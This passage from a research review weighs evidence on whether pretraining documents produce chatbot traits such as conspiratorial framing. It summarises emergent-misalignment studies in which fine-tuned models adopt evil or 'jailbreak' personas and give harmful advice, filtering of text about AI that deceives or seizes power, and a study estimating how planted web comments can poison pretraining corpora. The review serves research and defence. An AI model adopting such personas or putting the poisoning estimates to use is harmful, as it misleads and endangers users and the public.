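With an activation of (1, 2), a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an α of 5, the new activation is (4, 6). A negative α weakens the feature. If strengthening a feature makes a well-behaved model misbehave, and weakening it makes a misbehaving model behave, the feature very probably affects the behaviour. A large enough change to the activation makes any model write nonsense, so the studies below count only results in which at most 10% of answers are incoherent.

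Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a common form of fine-tuning can learn to add a fixed vector to the model's activations. If that vector lies along an existing feature, the effect is identical to steering with that feature. Narrow training could therefore amplify a feature that affects answers on every subject.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, which made it broadly misaligned. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers compared feature activity before and after fine-tuning, steered with the 1,000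 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly.

The most powerful of these, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Many of the ten stay active over long passages and don't depend on particular words, so they may help trace a style, which keyword searches mostly miss.

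Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad advice that fine-tuning rewards more likely, along with the character's other habits. The quotations came from an open collection of web pages, not from GPT-4o's training data, so they show what activates the feature but not where GPT-4o learned it.

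The researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Although the rewards contained no examples of how a villain talks, the model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. For this trait, a reward seems able to draw out a character the model had already learned. Huang and Cai found a similar mix of causes for sycophancy.

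### Ranking a million web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, took the search for documents much further. They used four open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and worked in four steps:

1. **Fine-tune.** They trained copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice. The harmful advice made 17–35% of answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The good advice produced almost no misaligned answers.
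2. **Compare.** They found the features that differed most between the two kinds of copies and picked about 30 candidates per model by hand.
3. **Steer.** Strengthening 25 of the 126 candidates made the original models misaligned. Random features from the same pool almost never did.
4. **Rank.** They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 causal features, averaged over the whole text.

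None of the causal features has a label that mentions conspiracy theories, but some resemble parts of the conspiratorial style.

| Feature | Model | What activates it | Misaligned answers when strengthened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona | Gemma 3 | Attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored" | 62.1% |
| Collective Mobilization Rhetoric | Gemma 2 | Urgent appeals to a collective "we" | 31.3% |
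| Clandestine Operation Framing | Gemma 2 | Heists, assassinations and other secret missions | 12.5% |
| Sarcastic Aside Generator | Gemma 3 | Snarky asides | 11.3% |
| Challenges Conventional Wisdom | Gemma 3 | Phrases that reject common assumptions | 7.5% |

The last column counts harmful answers of any kind, so it doesn't show whether strengthening the "Challenges Conventional Wisdom" feature would make Gemma 3 blame a swimming pool's closure on a conspiracy.

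The documents came from the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models, with equal numbers from 24 topics. Some features responded most to pages about dark villains, many of them fictional. Others responded to pages about domination and control, including first-person accounts by victims of abuse. Removing the top pages for such a feature would delete these accounts as well as pages about villains.

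The top pages for the sarcasm features, by contrast, shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism but covered many subjects. For some of these features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top thousand pages. An even spread over 24 topics would give each about 4%, so these features were not strongly tied to any one topic.

Ranking by average activation favours pages that keep the same tone throughout. Suppose a 200-token rant has an average activation of 2, and a 5,000-token article has an average activation of 10 in one 200-token paragraph and zero elsewhere. The article averages only 0.4 and ranks far below the rant, even though its paragraph is a much purer example. The ranking would also miss conspiratorial paragraphs scattered through otherwise neutral pages.

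To check the rankings, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the thousand top-ranked pages for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages contain something that strengthens it.

### Training on the pages themselves

The researchers then tested whether the pages could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they took the 50,000 top pages, screened them for quality and harmful content, and had a language model write a question that each page could answer. They kept the best thousand pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus and other web clutter but preserved the author's content and tone. In another, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The results for Gemma 3 were:

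| Training examples | Highest share of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers in that run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful advice from step 1 | 35.00% | 5.42% |
| Human-written pages, tidied up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the same pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

Training on the human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. Gentler training on 500 pages kept both Gemma models coherent, but fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic pairs caused more misalignment, even across models. After Gemma 2 was trained on pairs based on pages that Gemma 3 had ranked highly, 10.83% of its answers were misaligned.

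The gap between 10.42% and 3.96% suggests that the content of the pages matters. These percentages come from 25 misaligned answers out of 240 and 19 out of 480, with one training run for each. Vetter and colleagues made four such comparisons, and all four differed in the same direction, but only this one was statistically significant by itself. Across the four combined, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with the selected pages. The random pages apparently did not go through the screening for harmful content, so some of the gap may come from that screening instead of from the feature.

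The smaller percentages may not mean much. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored existing answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and got 4.5–5.9% misaligned answers. A result around 4% could therefore be a side effect of training on unusual data, even if the data is harmless.

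### Did the persona form in pretraining?

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may tie a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant role rather than create a new one. If so, pages about villains add little because the model has already learned how villains talk. A synthetic answer in a villain's voice is more effective because it shows the *assistant* talking that way.

The steering results fit this idea, since steering produced misaligned answers without any harmful training examples. But all four models had already been through post-training. The "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature responds to attempts to corrupt an AI assistant, so training the model to refuse such attempts may well have shaped that feature.

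Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide more direct evidence from saved versions of OLMo 3 7B. They had each version continue stories about a cruel character and a harmless one, and took the difference in average activity between the two as a direction for "evil". They did the same for three other traits, including sycophancy. Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, and such early directions could still steer the finished chat model. Preference optimisation weakened the harmful traits the most but didn't remove the directions.

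Because the trait appeared so early, a rare source is unlikely, at least for its first version. If the corpus was well shuffled, the model would have trained on only about 22 of any given 10,000 documents by the 0.22% mark. Later documents may still have mattered, because the early directions were quite different from the final ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't trace any of the directions to documents.

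In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a small set of persona directions in a Qwen model throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, which may explain the drop. The directions came from a chat model, so the experiment also doesn't show where they originated.

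The biggest gap in Vetter and colleagues' experiment is that the synthetic pairs differ from the web pages in both format and wording, and either difference could explain why the pairs worked better. Separating the two would require training a model on harmful answers that people had written to real questions. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o on several human-written datasets, including wrong answers to mathematics questions. In runs where the model stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The question-and-answer format therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause misalignment on its own, although an honest mistake in algebra is much milder than deliberately harmful advice.

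### Explanations without a persona

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that studies have supported rival explanations using different models and data, so no one can compare the explanations fairly. In their tests, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A single evil persona doesn't explain this well, though a mixture of personas could.

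Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each prompt was to the training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

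Li and colleagues also found that misalignment directions don't always carry over from one model to another. When they took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against a universal "evil" direction. The distance result is weaker evidence against personas, because a model might easily learn to adopt a persona mainly on prompts like those in its training.

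Misalignment may also come from training a model to contradict what it has already learned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen on wrong answers about harmless subjects such as mathematics and cooking. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. After training, the model wrote the wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. Persona directions could be used to detect false training data, but not to predict how much misalignment it would cause.

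Some explanations concern the training process. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that becoming harmful in general is a more stable and efficient solution than becoming harmful on one subject, a finding compatible with the persona explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to tell characters apart. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment appeared easy to reverse largely because the training answers differed in length.

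These disagreements affect where to look for a source. If bad behaviour spreads from the fine-tuning examples to prompts the model treats as similar, those examples explain more than any web page about villains. Pretraining would still matter, because it helps determine which prompts the model treats as similar. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a pretrained model's activity on a prompt could predict how aligned its answer would be after post-training and narrow fine-tuning.

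### Conspiratorial framing may have thousands of weak sources

None of these studies measured conspiratorial framing, so what follows is inference. Like sarcasm, it is a way of talking that works on any subject. If models represent it similarly, its top pages would include posts about vaccines, banks, football referees and town councils, and no topic or website would stand out. The framing would then have thousands of weak sources, perhaps too many and too varied to be the identifiable documents that the source account requires.

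The framing might instead behave more like the villain features, whose top pages came from a few topics. To find out, a researcher could use contrast pairs, like the plain and conspiratorial accounts of the pool closure, to get an SAE feature or direction, and should then test it by steering a chat model. If strengthening the feature makes the model describe the pool closure as a plot, and weakening it removes plots from answers that had them, the feature is worth tracing. If strengthening it only makes the answers ruder, the feature probably represents hostility instead.

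Tracing would be slow. Gemma 3 took about eight days to process one million pages, and at that speed a corpus of 3.2 billion documents would take about 70 years. A smaller model would be much faster, and a well-chosen sample could show whether the style is concentrated or spread out. But ranking pages by activation can't show that the top pages caused the model to write this way, because a novel may activate a feature strongly even if it wasn't in the training data.

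## Experiments that remove documents from pretraining

The most direct way to test whether a group of pages causes a behaviour is to train a model without them. Researchers have done this with text on subjects including dangerous biology, medicine and artificial intelligence. No published experiment appears to have removed conspiracy texts specifically. The closest study in subject, by Levy and colleagues, looked for memorised conspiracy theories in GPT-2 but removed nothing from its training data.

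### Two models that differ in their documents

Researchers train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the suspect documents. They keep the architecture, the settings and the number of tokens the same. To match the token count, they usually replace the removed documents with other text or repeat some of the remaining text. Both models then go through the same post-training and answer the same questions.

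Pretraining a model without certain documents shows how it behaves without them, whereas an attribution score only estimates this. The experiment also works when pages repeat each other, because it removes the whole group at once. It also captures any effect of post-training on the difference between models trained with and without the documents.

The drawback of these experiments is their cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) puts the cost of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000. Training five models on the full data and five on filtered data, enough to average out some of the random variation between runs, would cost $350,000. Testing thrillers as well as conspiracy sites would require five more models. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each version.

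Smaller models are much cheaper to train. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters, each in under 12 hours on 16 GPUs. At the same hourly price, each model would cost about $340. (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment.) But a model that small may write too clumsily for anyone to judge how it argues.

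### Removing specialised knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to know whether a model could be kept ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They measured this with a public test of related but fairly harmless knowledge, such as how viruses mutate. Their filter had two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document in the corpus with at least two of these terms was suspect.
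2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, read the suspect documents and let the harmless ones back in.

In the main corpus of 500 billion tokens, the keyword filter alone was used, and every document it flagged was removed, 8.42% of the total. The final stage of training used 50 billion tokens of better text. For one model, the keyword filter alone removed 9.36% of these documents, while for another, both filtering stages together removed 4.96%.

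The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each possible answer separately, and they had no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology. Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they still performed far worse than the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress the knowledge after pretraining were much easier to undo, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia text reversed them.

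However, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that had never seen a conspiracy theory in pretraining could presumably repeat one from a web page included in its prompt.

Enough later training can also undo the filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on biological sequences instead of human writing. After the researchers trained a filtered model on the withheld data and then fine-tuned it, they found no measurable gap between it and a model trained on all the data from the start.

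Removing whole documents can leave much of the targeted knowledge in a model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

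One likely reason is that documents about other subjects contain short medical passages. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Conspiracy theories also appear in single paragraphs of news reports and celebrity profiles, and a document filter would probably keep those pages.

### Are conspiracy theories like biology or like rudeness?

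Filtering has worked less well for toxic language and for willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant needs no precise knowledge. But the studies they compare used different models, filters and tests, which could also explain the difference.

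Repeating a particular conspiracy theory depends mostly on knowledge. A model can't bring up the grassy knoll unless its training data mentions it, so removing the few sites that carry an obscure theory should work well. Famous theories would be harder to remove because they also appear in encyclopedias, film reviews and debunking articles. A filter strict enough to remove every Kennedy theory would also remove much of the history of the assassination. The biology filter had an easier task because its subject has technical terms that most web pages never use.

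The general conspiratorial style of argument seems closer to rudeness. A model could probably write the answer about the closed swimming pool using what it learned from thrillers and investigative journalism. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering out conspiracy sites would remove many of the conspiracy theories a model knows but little of its ability to argue this way. Filtering could still change how often the model argues this way without encouragement, which has to be measured separately.

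### Removing text about AI

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best available guide to removing a tendency from a model by removing documents from pretraining, although it did not study conspiracy theories. They asked whether models behave worse because they are trained on the web's many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

Their filter dropped any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language model", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "manipulates". They preferred removing too much to missing anything, and the filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. A filter for conspiratorial framing could similarly pair words for powerful groups with words for secrecy, but it would also remove reporting on real conspiracies such as Watergate.

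The models then answered 2,671 questions drawn from articles about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one. Post-training consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Stage and instructions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gap in points |
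| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, told it is an AI | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Chat model, no system prompt | 35% | 31% | 4 |
| Chat model, told it is an AI assistant | 41% | 31% | 10 |
| Chat model, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 34% | 28% | 6 |

Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, because both prompts mention AI. Between those rows, the gap shrank by less than a third. On another 1,503 questions from textbooks, the gap fell from 18 points to 13 under the same conditions.

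Tice and colleagues write that the gap "largely disappears" in a different pair of models, both of which had also trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. These documents made up about 1% of their training text. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 9% of the time and the filtered one 4%. After it, they differed by only two or three points, and with no system prompt the filtered model was slightly worse. Adding the synthetic documents therefore reduced bad choices much more than filtering did.

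The 14-point gap calls for caution because the unfiltered base model scored not far from the 50% that guessing would give. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. Every question appeared in both orders, so this tendency pulls scores towards 50% and may explain some of the gap.

The post-training is another limitation. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking, and examples aimed at the behaviour tested in the questions might have closed more of the gap. It also didn't include reinforcement learning. The experiment makes it plausible that pretraining documents could affect conspiratorial framing in a finished chatbot, but it doesn't show how much of that effect would remain after training with a strong reward against such framing.

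### When bad documents make post-training easier

Tice and colleagues also trained a model with extra documents about badly behaved AI systems. As a base model, it chose the bad action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. After post-training, with no system prompt, it did so 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model, so text that worsens a base model's behavior can apparently improve the chat model's.

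Li and colleagues had found the same pattern with toxic language. They kept about 20 billion tokens of clean web text constant and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, until the posts made up as much as 25% of the mixture. That board is also known for conspiracy theories, but they measured only toxicity. They trained two models for each mixture and scored their replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. These are the scores on one of two sets of prompts:

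| What the researchers did after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan data started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but ended up less toxic under every method. Around 10% 4chan data usually worked best, and the benefit shrank when the share was much higher. After SFT, though, the two models scored nearly the same.

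Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the *entanglement* of a concept by comparing its direction with every other and taking the largest overlap:

entanglement of concept *i* = the largest |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one with another concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the average can't go below 0.43. A concept that was rare in the toy model's training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding more data for it brought it down towards their level. Pushing a model away from toxicity may therefore disturb unrelated abilities if toxicity is rare in the corpus. Simple classifiers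 also recognised toxic text from the larger models' internal activity somewhat better when those models had been trained on 4chan, which fits this explanation.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they removed harmful text. They scored web pages for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. Then they gave every model the same safety training, followed by some harmless training on school mathematics, and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests.

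| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus unsafe ones rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe pages had never learned to recognise harmful requests. The safest pages are also fewer and less varied, which may have hurt the model in other ways. But the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford were testing knowledge removal, so their result is at least consistent with the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw.

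The mathematics training matters because the models had looked almost equally safe before it, with success rates near zero, and anyone comparing them then would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference. Such differences don't always resurface. Tice and colleagues ran a comparable test with multiple-choice questions and programming, and their models mostly stayed the same. It would still be worth giving a pair of chat models some unrelated training before concluding that neither leans towards conspiratorial framing.

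These results also complicate the prediction that removing the suspect documents will reduce the framing and keep it low. A model trained without conspiracy sites might be less conspiratorial as a base model but more so as a chat model, because it learned too little about the framing for post-training to suppress it well. A researcher who tested only the chat models would then conclude that the sites were harmless or even useful. Testing both the base and chat models avoids this mistake.

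### Removing documents for part of the training

The experiment takes less compute if it starts from a partly trained model instead of from scratch. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of the open OLMo 2 models from early in pretraining. They changed some of the documents that came next, repeated that stretch of training and compared the result with the original.

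The researchers first looked at facts the models had learned during this stretch of pretraining, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing every document that mentioned both terms in a fact, like Paris and France, made the models less likely to learn it. But their accuracy on such facts remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what they would get by always giving the most common answer. The models stopped learning the facts completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned *either* term. This affected between 17% and 44% of the documents in the stretch, while replacing only those that mentioned both terms affected at most 4.7%.

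The models may have kept learning because they had seen the two terms together earlier in training, or because they could connect them through other documents. The equivalent for a conspiracy theory would be a model that still links the CIA to Kennedy's death after every page linking them has been removed. The only sure way to prevent this might be to remove every page about either the CIA or Kennedy's death, which would not be a small, identifiable group of sources.

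Nadkarni and colleagues also tested ways of choosing which documents to replace. For school science questions, replacing the documents that the keyword formula BM25 ranked highest cut the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to 48%. Replacing those chosen by an embedding search cut it only to 59%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so neither method found every document that helped the model answer.

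Another of their experiments may be a better model for studying style. They swapped male and female pronouns on pages that mentioned stereotyped jobs, without removing any documents, and this reduced the models' gender bias. A researcher could rewrite conspiratorial passages to remove the conspiratorial framing but keep the boiler, the council and the developer. The original and rewritten corpora would then cover the same subjects, whereas deleting whole pages also changes how much of the training text is about politics or medicine.

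Exact repeats of a training run still gave slightly different models, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to how the work is divided among chips. A small difference between two individual models could therefore easily be noise. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each test on facts like the one about Paris five times.

### Will developers keep filtering?

All of this assumes that developers can leave text out without making the model much worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that this may not be true for very large models. They trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they were trained for long enough.

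The researchers project that using all of Common Crawl would beat using a standard filter once training reaches around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens and the full collection has 240 trillion.

If developers loosen their filters, models will be trained on more conspiracy theories. Mohri and colleagues name these as an example of harmful content but argue that such content is fairly rare. Their evidence is a short check of exam questions, for which they found far more pages supporting the correct answer than contradicting it. But the questions were on subjects such as astronomy and world religions, where one wouldn't expect to find many conspiracy theories.

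These experiments measured how well the models predicted ordinary text and answered benchmark questions. A model can improve at both and also become more conspiratorial. The filters tested select documents by language and quality rather than truth, so the results are little help in estimating how much removing conspiracy sites in particular would hurt performance.

### How to read a result of no difference

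A model trained without conspiracy pages might still use conspiratorial framing as often as one trained with them. The incentive account would predict this on new topics such as the pool, but several other things could also explain it.

The filter may have missed too many documents. *DETER* (2026) reports that a medical classifier, set to the best balance between misses and false alarms, would leave 15% of medical documents in the corpus. It also cites evidence that a model quickly gets better at a subject when even a few documents on it remain. If 0.5% of a corpus of 3.2 billion documents were conspiratorial, a filter that missed 15% of them would leave 2.4 million. A stricter filter leaves fewer, but because conspiratorial documents are rare, most of what it removes will be harmless. In its main experiments, *DETER* discarded a fifth of all tokens to remove the medical ones.

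A perfect filter for conspiracy sites would still leave thrillers, debunking articles and news reports that quote believers. If the model learned the conspiratorial style from those, the style would still come from pretraining data, but not from the documents the researcher suspected. Traits can even pass to a model through training data that looks unrelated to them.

The test may also be too small to detect an effect. If removing the pages cut the framing from 2% of answers to 1%, a researcher would need about 2,300 answers from each model to have a good chance of noticing. That figure does not account for random differences between training runs, so the researcher would also need to train several models with the pages and several without.

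Some of these explanations are easy to check by prompting the filtered base model with unfinished sentences about famous topics. If it still completes them with detailed conspiracy theories, as GPT-2 did for Levy and colleagues, the filter missed too much of the material, and the model's answers about the pool prove very little. If it no longer produces the theories but still explains the pool's closure as a plot as often as the unfiltered model does, it probably didn't learn this kind of explanation from conspiracy sites.

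## Experiments that add documents to training

Researchers can also test a group of documents by adding them to a model's training and seeing whether its answers change. This usually takes much less computation than removing documents, because training can continue from an existing model instead of starting again. However, if extra conspiracy pages made a model more conspiratorial, that would show only that such pages can produce the framing, not that they produced it in any chatbot people use.

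No published experiment appears to have added conspiratorial text and then measured conspiratorial framing. Researchers have instead added government-scripted news, praise for companies, false facts and misinformation about a natural disaster.

### From state media to chatbots' answers

The most complete attempt to connect a corpus with chatbots' answers concerns political slant. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether news that governments write or select makes chatbots more favourable to those governments. They focused on China, where they had two collections of state-coordinated text: 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

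| Question | What the researchers did | Result | What kind of evidence it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this text in training corpora? | Compared it with 189 million Chinese documents in the open corpus CulturaX | 1.64% of the documents matched | A count in a proxy corpus |
| Did commercial models train on it? | Gave GPT and Claude models the first half of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases | The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them | A strong sign of training, but not of any effect on answers |
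| Can it change answers? | Continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on it | After 6,400 scripted articles, answers were more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time | Causal, for one open model |
| Do chatbots praise China more in Chinese? | Had nine people compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English | They found the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time | Causal for the language of the question, correlational for the training data |
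| Does this happen with real questions? | Repeated the comparison with about 950 questions from internet users | Same pattern | As above |
| Does it happen elsewhere? | Compared answers about 37 countries in the local language and in English | The less press freedom a country had, the more the local language favoured its rulers | Correlational |

Among CulturaX documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched state-coordinated text, while documents about football or the weather matched at around the overall rate. These rates are more informative than a comparison with Chinese Wikipedia. The 3.1 million matching documents are about 41 times as many as CulturaX's pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but that figure is a bit misleading because it implies that CulturaX has only about 76,000 of the site's more than a million articles.

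Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from sites that had apparently copied the text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, instead counted state media by web address in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two studies used different corpora, but the gap suggests that counting by web address can miss most copies of a text.

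Li and Haider's team also found that state media's share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, while the portion of those pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. The latest jump happened mostly because independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers. State media can be a major source in languages with little text online, and it supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur.

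### What the Llama experiment shows

The Llama experiment is the only step in the chain that changed a model's training data. Waight and colleagues trained copies of the model, each on up to 64,000 documents from one of three sources: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy ordinary post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China.

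All three sources made the answers more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The original model and the copy trained on random pages both answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

Scripted and other state news covered the same events, so the extra effect of the scripted articles must come from how they framed those events or what they claimed about them.

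The experiment probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2 had trained on relatively little Chinese, and the new text came near the end of training. The researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents have more influence. The 80% figure is the share of comparisons in which one answer was more favourable, however slightly, so it doesn't measure the size of the change.

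The language comparisons have other possible explanations. Chinese writing may be more favourable to the government even where officials were not involved, and training on random Chinese pages did make Llama more favourable. Developers may also do less post-training in some languages. Neither explanation rules out an effect of state media, and a repeat with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries found the same relationship with press freedom. But nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-5.5 without the state media, so the effect of state media on its answers remains an inference. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is conclusive, but that state influence best explains the results of all six.

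They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. Famous conspiracy theories in English partly meet the first two conditions, since believers repeat the same slogans, but they don't meet the third. The conspiratorial *style* seems a much harder case because it has thousands of independent authors and no set wording.

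### Does a slant survive post-training?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed slanted text into pretraining from the beginning, which is closer to how a web page would affect a real model. They first estimated how often a comment under someone else's article would end up in a corpus. They did this by simulation, without posting anything on real sites:

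- 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had comments.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted into their copies of such pages.
- The filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3, then kept 5.5% of the pages.

Multiplying these gives 0.13% of all crawled pages, or about 4% of pages with comments. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%), but a campaign would have to comment on every available page to reach it. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often (7.2%), so conspiracy theories that readers post under news articles presumably get into corpora too.

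Graf and colleagues then trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They added short texts to the pretraining data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and later used SFT to train the models on ordinary chat and safety examples. They measured preference as how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how much the slanted texts shifted that preference when they made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

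| Parameters | Shift before SFT, in points | Shift after SFT, in points | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

With only three pairs of companies and 20 test items for each, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. It is still clear overall that SFT unrelated to these companies removed most of the slant, and that it removed more from the larger models.

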